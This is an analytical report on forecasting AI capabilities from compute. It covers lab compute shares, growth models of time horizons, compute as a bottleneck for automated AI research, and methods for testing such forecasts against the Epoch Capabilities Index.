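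$$3.42\ \text{million} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.57\ \text{million}$$

The formula is exact, but the 35% could be anywhere from 20% to 61%, and the 57% anywhere from 40% to 81%. Outside evidence doesn't narrow these ranges much. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. With half going to the cloud, that would leave only a tenth for consumer Gemini, advertising, search, maps and everything else, which seems too little.

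The share of Meta's compute that reaches its laboratory is also hard to estimate, and Meta discloses less. Its recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, are large AI models that run on the same kinds of chips. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Meta then hired heavily for its laboratory and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI lets the laboratory's share vary from 33% to 80% and describes the result as "vibe-sy". A better count of Nvidia's sales would barely improve the estimate, because the uncertainty is about how Meta divides its chips.

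### Research, serving and the final run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Based on press reports, it lists Anthropic's 2025 spending as $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving, so research took about 60% of the combined amount.

Research took a larger share of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the prospectus that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of compute spending in that half-year. The share a year earlier was 52% (own arithmetic). Total compute spending rose 3.8-fold, and the research part nearly fivefold (own arithmetic). Anthropic says it didn't have enough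 chips to meet demand, so the share spent on serving customers was low partly because it couldn't serve them all. These shares are also of dollars spent, and the shares of chips may differ.

"Internal use" includes employees running the company's own models, which is growing fast elsewhere too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Such use may speed up research, but it doesn't directly add to the FLOP used in a training run.

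Laboratories use most of their remaining research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of released models. Before committing to a large run, they test methods on smaller ones, and many of those tests lead nowhere. Epoch AI has estimated that such experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with a similar pattern at other laboratories.

A single training run can use a small share of a company's chips. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest run it disclosed the following year, for the never-released Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. That was about 6% of the 562,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta had running at the end of 2024 (own arithmetic).

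OpenAI's GPT-5 is harder to predict from chip totals. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily in 2025, it roughly doubled between the release of GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August (own arithmetic). A forecaster who assumed that flagship training runs grow with the fleet would therefore have expected GPT-5 to use about twice as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

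This pair of models shows that a laboratory can change the size of its main run faster than the world's supply of chips can change, and that over six months the laboratory's choice mattered more. But it is only one pair, and OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so it doesn't show that run size and chip supply have permanently stopped moving together.

### Growth in chips and growth in share

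A laboratory's compute is the world's compute multiplied by the laboratory's share of it, so the yearly growth factors multiply too:

$$g_{\text{laboratory}} = g_{\text{world}} \times g_{\text{share}}$$

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold, its share of that stock grew 1.5-fold. If its compute grew only 3.2-fold, as its cloud bill suggests, its share hardly changed (own arithmetic). OpenAI's compute can keep growing with the world's stock for as long as chip makers expand, but it can't outgrow that stock indefinitely because its share can't pass 100%.

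Epoch AI gives an example based on OpenAI and Anthropic, which together held 15% to 20% of running compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their share would rise by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

Since Epoch AI published that example in May 2026, world growth has come in lower, at 2.6-fold a year, while spending on compute still grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Starting again from 20%, the results vary widely (own arithmetic):

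| Yearly growth of the two laboratories | Yearly growth of the world | Years until their share doubles | Years until it would reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 11.2 |

Choosing between the last two rows requires estimating how much compute OpenAI's spending buys, and recent price changes make that difficult. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, threefold growth in OpenAI's spending would mean 3.9-fold growth in its compute. But Epoch AI also reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI paid 30% more for each unit of compute, the same growth in spending would mean only 2.3-fold growth in compute, and its share of the world's compute would be falling (own arithmetic).

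Recent contracts suggest that price can greatly change how much compute a given sum buys. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100e an hour (own arithmetic), compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, and Sacra, an investor-research site, reports that $5 billion of Anthropic's compute was short-term capacity at higher cost. For the quarter, $10 billion would rent 3 million H100e at $1.50 an hour but only 1 million at $4.50, which is fewer than Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). We therefore can't tell how fast Anthropic's fleet grew from its total spending alone.

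Some of Anthropic's growth also came from a competitor's fleet. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e. This equaled nearly a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and almost half of SpaceXAI's (own arithmetic). The deal added nothing to the world's stock or to the five laboratories' combined total, and a database that lists chips by owner would show no change.

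### What this does to a forecast

Extending the laboratories' past growth eventually gives them more chips than exist. If the two laboratories' compute grew fourfold a year for five years from a 20% share, while the world's grew 2.6-fold a year, they would end up with 1.7 times the world's entire stock (own arithmetic). The practical limit is well below 100%, because other companies have contracts and profitable uses for chips. If the limit were 60%, the two laboratories would reach it in about two and a half years, around the middle of 2028 (own arithmetic).

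From then on, the laboratories' compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes 1.7 years, whereas at 2.6-fold it takes 2.4 years (own arithmetic). A forecast that missed this slowdown would date later capabilities too early, and the error would grow with each tenfold increase.

World growth may not stay at 2.6-fold, however, because the laboratories' own demand helps to pay for new factories and data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's contracts that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. A financing limit becomes harder to avoid later. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth once the spare share is gone would require AI investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. Investment would have to rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to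 more than $4 trillion in 2029 (own arithmetic), which is hard to imagine unless AI has already sped up economic growth a great deal.

Even after the limit slows growth in the laboratories' total compute, their largest training runs could keep growing at the old rate for a year or more, so a slowdown in the fleet need not show up immediately in the models. A laboratory that uses 10% of its research compute on its largest run can triple that run without adding chips if it gives up some experiments. It can also move chips from serving to research, as Anthropic's spending did in relative terms. Both shifts are limited and have drawbacks, since experiments produce algorithmic progress and revenue from customers pays for chips.

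## How is a compute figure turned into a capability forecast?

Forecasters turn compute figures into capability forecasts in three main ways. They can estimate how much of the compute will go into a single training run and what the resulting model could do. They can extrapolate from the past relation between growth in compute and growth in capability. Or they can estimate the largest training run that power, chips and money would allow. All three methods require an assumption about algorithmic progress, and researchers disagree about how much that progress itself depends on compute.

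### From the world's chips to one training run

The most direct method multiplies the compute stock by a series of shares. Take the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025, and let them grow 2.6-fold a year for two years, to 108 million. Assume that OpenAI keeps its 11% share and gives half of it to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. If that still holds, and a single run gets all of it, then:

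$$108\ \text{million} \times 0.11 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \approx 590{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

Over a year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP (own arithmetic).

The forecaster then accounts for algorithmic progress. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They round the product down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. They regard this calculation as tractable and the step from effective compute to capability as the hard part of the forecast.

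The last step, from effective compute to capability, requires a curve fitted to past models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates from two families of models that the time horizon rises with roughly the 0.45 power of effective compute, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the horizon doubles about every nine months. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, which would cut the doubling time to under six months with the same number of chips (own arithmetic).

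Another problem with multiplying compute by algorithmic progress is that the two may not be separable. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that puts algorithmic progress in pretraining (the initial stage of learning from text) at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If some methods help only at large scale, a slowdown in compute would also remove part of what forecasters now count as algorithmic progress.

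I think the weakest input, though, is the fraction of compute that goes into one run.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, needed this fraction to predict how many models would exceed the compute thresholds in AI laws. In their data, the largest model of the year took 46% of the training compute of all released models in 2020, 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2024. They let this share vary between 5% and 50%. They also assumed that 40% of all AI compute goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, but noted a public estimate of 90% for 2024.

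The intervals captured every count checked for 2020 to 2023. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the shares came from the same years and some intervals were wide. For 2023, the interval for models above 10^23 FLOP was 36 to 128, and the true number was 54.

A forecaster also can't apply their percentages directly to a chip count. The released models in their data used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. About 5,300 H100e could do that in a year, or twice as many chips if they used 16-bit numbers, and OpenAI alone had about 103,000 H100e by December 2023 (own arithmetic). Applying a 40% training share to the world's chips would give far too large a figure.

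Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from money instead of the shares. It multiplies the cost of the largest cluster by the computing power each dollar buys and by the length of the run. Its median scenario extends the historical growth in training compute, 4.6-fold a year, to 2030. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the largest run's share of it would rise about 1.8-fold a year (own arithmetic), which can't go on for long.

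In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit compute-based models for their measurable quantities and explicit assumptions. They also warn that modest changes to some inputs can move the predicted date by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated the most influential models.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

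Whitfill and colleagues avoid most of the shares by working with growth rates. Their model, published in November 2025, has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. *E* is experimental compute. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The derivation then takes four steps, with *g* standing for a growth rate:

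1. Since the horizon depends only on *AC*, it grows in proportion to the combined growth of compute and algorithms: $g_Y = \gamma(g_C + g_A)$. Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which gives $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$.
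3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, $g$. Then $g_Y = \gamma(1+\lambda/\beta)\,g$.
4. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Within the model, that is possible only if *γ* was constant too, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

This gives the forecasting formula:

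$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold. If a laboratory's compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months. If it slowed to 2.6-fold, the recent growth rate of the world's stock, the doubling time would be about ten months (own arithmetic).

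Much of this effect comes from the second equation. With Whitfill and colleagues' values (*γ* of about 0.45 and *λ/β* of about 0.95), roughly half of past horizon growth came directly from training compute and half from algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time only to about nine months (own arithmetic).

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They took future spending from OpenAI's own projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems are forecast to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend.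 At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon has to grow more to reach one month, so more of that growth comes after the slowdown. The slowdown would hardly delay a milestone that AI systems reach before 2028.

The result is sensitive to the shape of the curve. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed extra compute to lengthen the horizon less at larger scales, which their data weakly support, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The assumption that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute matters less. If training takes 10% of research compute and grows fourfold a year while experiments grow threefold, the horizon grows about a tenth faster than the formula predicts (own arithmetic).

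Many things grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, including staff and spending, so two straight lines on a logarithmic chart can't show that compute caused the rise in the horizon. The causal claim rests on the equations, especially the assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say they chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and that it rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. The horizon also may not have doubled steadily every seven months, since later measurements put the doubling time since 2024 closer to three months.

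### What power, chips and money allow

Forecasters can use physical limits to identify projected training runs that are too large, but not to date a capability. Epoch AI added up the power that all the training runs in its scenarios would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch lowered the investment in both. The revised median scenario has a $200 billion cluster by 2030, after which growth in investment slows from about threefold to 1.2-fold a year because power and chips run short.

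The limits can be compared by converting each into chips. At the 2025 price of a B300, and before paying for servers and networking, $200 billion buys about 11.8 million H100e. If these need as much power per H100e as a GB200, they would draw about 9.7 gigawatts, five times what OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could do about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. If the developer could get only five gigawatts, its largest run would be about half that size, whatever its budget (own arithmetic). Chips in 2030 will do more per dollar and per watt, so the real ceiling should be higher.

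The weakest assumption is that the limits won't change. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario reaches a $1 trillion cluster by 2030 because developers get around red tape and build faster than expected. Developers may also build less than the limits allow. In the conservative scenario, investment stops at $30 billion, far below the median, because AI progress disappoints investors.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

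All of these forecasts would be too slow if AI systems took over AI research and no longer needed more chips to speed it up. Whether that could happen depends on how easily labour can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine experimental compute *K* and labour *L* into research effort as follows, with *w* as the weight on compute:

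$$\text{effort} = \left(wK^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-w)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour with no more compute. Research effort rises about 30-fold if *σ* is 2, tenfold if *σ* is 1 (the limiting case of the formula), and about twofold if *σ* is 0.5. With *σ* at 0.5, even unlimited labour could do no more than double research effort (own arithmetic).

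Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that more research labour could greatly advance AI R&D. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. If AI systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, they could do the work of about 20 million researchers. They could choose experiments better, extrapolate more accurately from small ones and make each one cheaper. They could also look for improvements that need no experiments.

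Progress accelerates if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when a quantity called the returns to research effort is above 1. The central estimates for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of the underlying estimates, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided that neither compute nor data limited it.

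Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval includes values well below 1. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The returns would then be lower if compute stopped growing, which is the case in dispute.

The opposing argument is that small experiments often mislead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites practitioners who report that many ideas work well at small scale and then fail at larger ones. Whitfill and Wu build this into a second version of their model, in which what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

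$$\text{near-frontier experiments} = x \times \frac{\text{experimental compute}}{\text{training compute of frontier models}}$$

The factor *x* is larger if researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise the number of experiments, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more efficient by the same proportion. If training runs grow as fast as experimental compute, a laboratory can't run more of these experiments, however many chips it adds.

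Whitfill and Wu tested both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. In the first version, this looks like substitution of compute for labour, and *σ* is about 2.6. But frontier models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to pay. The second version therefore gives a *σ* of about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

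The data, 27 yearly observations with rough compute figures, are not enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory spent a third as much compute on experiments as on training, whereas the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 used earlier in this section implies nine times as much. A wrong but constant ratio would leave *σ* unchanged, but they acknowledge that a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort the second result.

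### How far compute limits automated research

Papers published in 2026 leave open how much of a bottleneck compute is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that the extent of the bottleneck is "not publicly established". In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, but some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

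Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a measurement. They calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing, each extra point on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, and they think it is rising. The calculation depends on uncertain inputs, and they found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems as researchers.

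If the 9% figure is right, progress still depends on growth in staff and compute, but AI assistance amplifies it. The feedback is at 60% of the threshold, so each gain in algorithms eventually leads to another gain 60% as large, which leads to another 60% as large as that, and so on. The total is 2.5 times the original gain (own arithmetic). A forecaster who took the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from years when AI contributed little to research would therefore underestimate the pace of progress.

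Whitfill and colleagues consider a milder version of the labour argument in an appendix, where human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress alongside experimental compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This barely changes the forecast, but only because human staff grows slowly. The table extends the same calculation to other cases, starting from a seven-month doubling time and fourfold yearly growth in compute (own arithmetic, except the first row):

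| What drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time after compute growth halves |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 14 months |
| Experimental compute and human staff growing 1.6-fold a year | about 13 months |
| Neither, so that it continues at its old pace | about 9 months |
| Experimental compute and AI labour growing sevenfold a year | about 7 months |

In the last row, AI labour fully offsets the slowdown. This is a middle case, because the appendix sets *σ* at 1. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the answer goes back to 14 months.

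Sevenfold growth in AI labour is plausible. Capacity to run agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, and Genewein and colleagues report that the efficiency of running models improves roughly threefold a year. Together these give nearly 14-fold yearly growth. But AI researchers also need chips to run. If growth in agent capacity also halved on a log scale, to about 2.1-fold a year, AI labour would grow a little over sixfold (own arithmetic). A forecaster therefore still needs a chip count, even if labour can replace experiments.

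## How can such a forecast be tested?

A chart of the ECI against the logarithm of the compute stock shows a nearly straight line. The chart would look much the same even if chips had no effect on capability, because the ECI and the logarithm of the stock have both risen steadily over the same few years.

### Why a close fit proves little

The British statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. No one believes that church weddings caused the deaths. Yule pointed out that each year's figure tends to be close to the previous year's, so 46 yearly figures provide far less evidence than 46 independent observations would.

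In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold measured how often a standard significance test finds a relation between unrelated series. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The test should find a relation in about 5% of such pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters. Economists call this spurious regression.

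AI data are at least as prone to spurious correlation. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. The correlation between their scores and release dates is 0.99 (own arithmetic). Anything that grows at a constant rate forms a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale, so the balance of a savings account with fixed interest would fit the ECI as well as release date does, and a count of chips could hardly fit better.

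Comparing changes instead of levels removes the shared trend. The table, calculated for this report, uses the stock estimates given earlier and the best ECI score at the end of each half-year.

| Half-year | Growth of the compute stock | Rise in the best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 1.8× | 4.8 points |
| July–December 2025 | 1.6× | 7.6 points |
| January–June 2026 | 1.6× | 7.4 points |

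At the four dates that bound these periods, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the stock is 0.99, but the correlation between their changes over the three periods is −0.99. Three changes are too few to establish any relationship, including a negative one, and the stock figure for mid-2026 is rough.

The result also depends on the assumed deployment lag, because growth in chips in one half-year may only affect scores in the next. With a lag of six months, two pairs of observations remain, and the larger growth in chips is paired with the larger gain in the ECI. A forecaster who picks the lag after seeing the data can therefore find either a positive or a negative relationship, so the lag should be fixed in advance.

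Short-run changes are noisy because errors in the scores and chip counts are large compared with half a year's progress. Errors in the measured growth of compute also make its effect look weaker than it is, so a weak relation between short-run changes is poor evidence against a real link. Changes over longer periods are less noisy, but there are fewer of them.

### Forecasting data that the forecaster hasn't seen

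A better test is to fit the relation on early data, forecast later data, and compare the errors with those of the naive baseline. The simplest compute forecast assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of ECI points. It follows that:

$$\text{predicted gain} = \text{past gain} \times \frac{\log(\text{future compute growth})}{\log(\text{past compute growth})}$$

The two growth factors cover periods of equal length, such as a year. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the fraction equals 1 and the forecast is identical to the naive baseline. A compute figure can therefore improve on the baseline only when the growth rate of compute changes. A good fit over years of steady growth in both series doesn't show that chip counts improve the forecast.

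Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to test forecasts on unseen data, although it doesn't use compute. It fits eight curves to each of four capability measures. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, it first fits every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measures how far each curve's predictions miss the later scores. It then adds one observation, refits the curves and repeats. Epoch AI decided in advance to compare the curves mainly on their six-month forecasts, and checked whether dropping single observations or short blocks of data would change which curve ranked first.

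On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. This baseline is hard for a compute forecast to beat, and for 2024 it is also unfair. The first reasoning models appeared that September, so a forecaster in June couldn't have known the distinction would matter.

### Scoring the whole forecast

A single-number forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Between the end of June 2025 and the end of June 2026, the best ECI score rose 15.0 points, from 147.5 to 162.5. Suppose one forecaster had expected a rise of 12 points and another 15, each with a normally distributed forecast and a standard deviation of 3 points.

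The Brier score for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster's distribution gives a 25% probability of a gain of at least 14 points, and the second's gives 63%. The event happened, so they score 0.56 and 0.14 (own arithmetic). Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

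The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\right)^2dx$$

Here *F(x)* is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of *x* or less, and *y* is the actual outcome. The second term is 1 when *x* is at least *y*, and 0 otherwise. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error. The forecaster who expected 12 points scores 1.8 and the one who expected 15 scores 0.7. Had the first forecaster been more confident, with a standard deviation of 1, the score would have been worse, at 2.4 (own arithmetic).

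Interval coverage checks a forecaster's confidence across many forecasts. About nine in ten outcomes should fall inside their 90% intervals. Judging coverage takes dozens of outcomes, because a forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still get four out of four right about a quarter of the time (own arithmetic). Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

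### Using the figures that existed at the time

A test can be misleading if it gives the forecaster information that became available only after the forecast date. Epoch AI released its chip sales database in January 2026 and its estimates of the leading laboratories' compute only in September 2026. Any test of how well these series would have predicted progress in 2024 therefore has to use estimates made afterwards by people who already knew how the industry had developed. A one-year forecast based on the first edition of the sales database can't be scored until January 2027.

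The capability scores also change between editions. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.3 in one of Epoch AI's earlier tables, 146.8 in a later one and 147.1 in the September 2026 edition. GPT-5's score stayed near 150 because Epoch AI uses it as an anchor. The estimated gain from o3 to GPT-5 therefore fell from more than five points to about three, although neither model had changed (own arithmetic). That revision could make a correct forecast of progress between April and August 2025 count as wrong.

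Other indexes can change within days. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* ("The leadership race in AI") reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis changed its index twice in one week in September 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped one that models had nearly maxed out, which changed the scores to 55 and 57. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and both models scored 53. A forecast that Fable 5.1 would lead was therefore correct under the first two versions of the index but not the third.

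A forecaster can avoid these disputes by naming the edition that will settle the forecast and saving a copy of the data. Revised data are usually more accurate, so they are still useful for studying whether compute causes progress, but they can't show how well anyone could have forecast at the time.

### The acceleration of 2024

A change in the speed of progress is the most informative event in the data for testing a compute forecast. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI score between December 2021 and December 2025, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

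The acceleration is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. Only 17 record-setting models determine the lines. When Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its data and refitted the lines, 90% of the estimates of the speed-up fell between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, and 90% of the estimates of the break's date fell between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled sets of record models, depending on the penalty applied for the extra complexity. The method also assumes a single sudden break, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

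In the September 2026 edition, Epoch AI divides the models by type instead. The record for reasoning models rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The higher rate has therefore lasted well into 2026, so the acceleration is unlikely to have been a one-off jump.

It is less clear how far the acceleration extends beyond mathematics and programming. Epoch AI compared eight curves and found the acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could be hard to detect.

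### A worked test

The following test is an own illustration, and all its arithmetic is own. It starts with the best-known figure for compute, the 3.3-fold yearly growth of AI chip capacity since 2022. Growth of 3.3-fold is 0.52 of a tenfold increase, because log₁₀ 3.3 = 0.52. If the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, then:

$$\frac{8}{0.52} \approx 15 \qquad \frac{15}{0.52} \approx 29$$

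A tenfold increase in the chip stock corresponded to a gain of 15 ECI points in the earlier period and 29 in the later one. The relationship between chips and capability was therefore not constant across the two periods.

Comparing chip sales and the ECI over the same periods makes the failure worse, because capability growth sped up while sales growth slowed. Quarterly chip sales grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold per year after that. The ECI gained about 10 points per tenfold increase in sales before the break and 38 after it.

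Algorithmic progress may well have sped up too, so testing the forecast requires an independent measure of that progress. If a forecaster infers it from whatever gain the chips don't explain, no result could count against the forecast.

The next step is to let the link change once and check whether the newer link forecasts well. The test year runs from July 2025 to June 2026. Over that year, the stock grew 2.6-fold and the actual gain was 15.0 points.

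| Past ECI gain per year | Past yearly growth of compute | Growth in the test year | Compute forecast | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (April 2024–December 2025) | 3.3× (since 2022) | 2.6× | 12 | 15 |
| 17.5 (July 2024–June 2025) | about 3.6× (same year) | 2.6× | 13 | 17.5 |
| 15 (April 2024–December 2025) | 2.5× (quarterly sales since 2024) | 2.6× | 16 | 15 |
| 15 (April 2024–December 2025) | 3.3× (since 2022) | 4.6× (capacity to run agents) | 19 | 15 |

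The naive baseline is much more accurate with the headline figures in the first row, but its 15-point rate comes from data up to December 2025, which already include half of the test year. In the second row, where the data stop at June 2025, the compute forecast misses by about 2 points and the naive baseline by 2.5. The 3.6-fold growth in that row is a rough estimate that assumes sales in the second half of 2024 grew at their average rate since then.

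The second row is the fairest of the four comparisons, but it still favours compute because it uses the true 2.6-fold growth, which nobody knew in June 2025. A forecaster who extended the stock's past growth would have reproduced the naive baseline. To beat that baseline, they would also have had to predict the slowdown in chip growth.

The third row shows that most of the gap between the two forecasts in the first row comes from the choice of compute series. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown at about the same rate as the stock did in the test year, so this measure shows hardly any slowdown and the forecast stays close to the baseline.

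The last row uses growth in capacity to run agents, but the link it applies was estimated from peak chip speed. A proper test would also need the past growth rate of agent capacity. If that capacity had also grown 4.6-fold a year, the forecast would be 15 points, the same as the baseline.

### Noise, lags and the number of observations

The observed 15.0 points is uncertain by about four points in either direction, based on the 90% intervals around the scores at the start and end of the test year and assuming the two errors are independent (own arithmetic). The last forecast in the table is at the edge of that range, and the others are well inside it.

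The test's start and end dates also matter, because the record rises in jumps. GPT-5 raised it to 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, which was still the record on 7 August. The gain over a test year starting on 7 August 2025 is therefore 12.5 points, and the compute forecast of 12 would beat the baseline. A line fitted through all the record reasoning models rises about 14 points a year, which does not clearly favor either forecast.

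The strongest case for compute assumes that chips take about a year to affect models. Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023, but the best ECI score barely moved between GPT-4's release that March and the following February. With a one-year lag, the 2023 surge would show up in 2024, when the best score rose by 16.5 points, and the slower growth of 2024 would show up in 2025, when it rose by 12.4. The smaller rise follows the slower growth, as expected, but a forecaster who estimated the link from 2023 chip sales and the 2024 score gain would have predicted a rise of 8.4 points for 2025, an error of 4.0. Repeating the previous year's gain would have given an error of 4.1 (own arithmetic), so compute only ties with this baseline, even with a lag chosen in hindsight.

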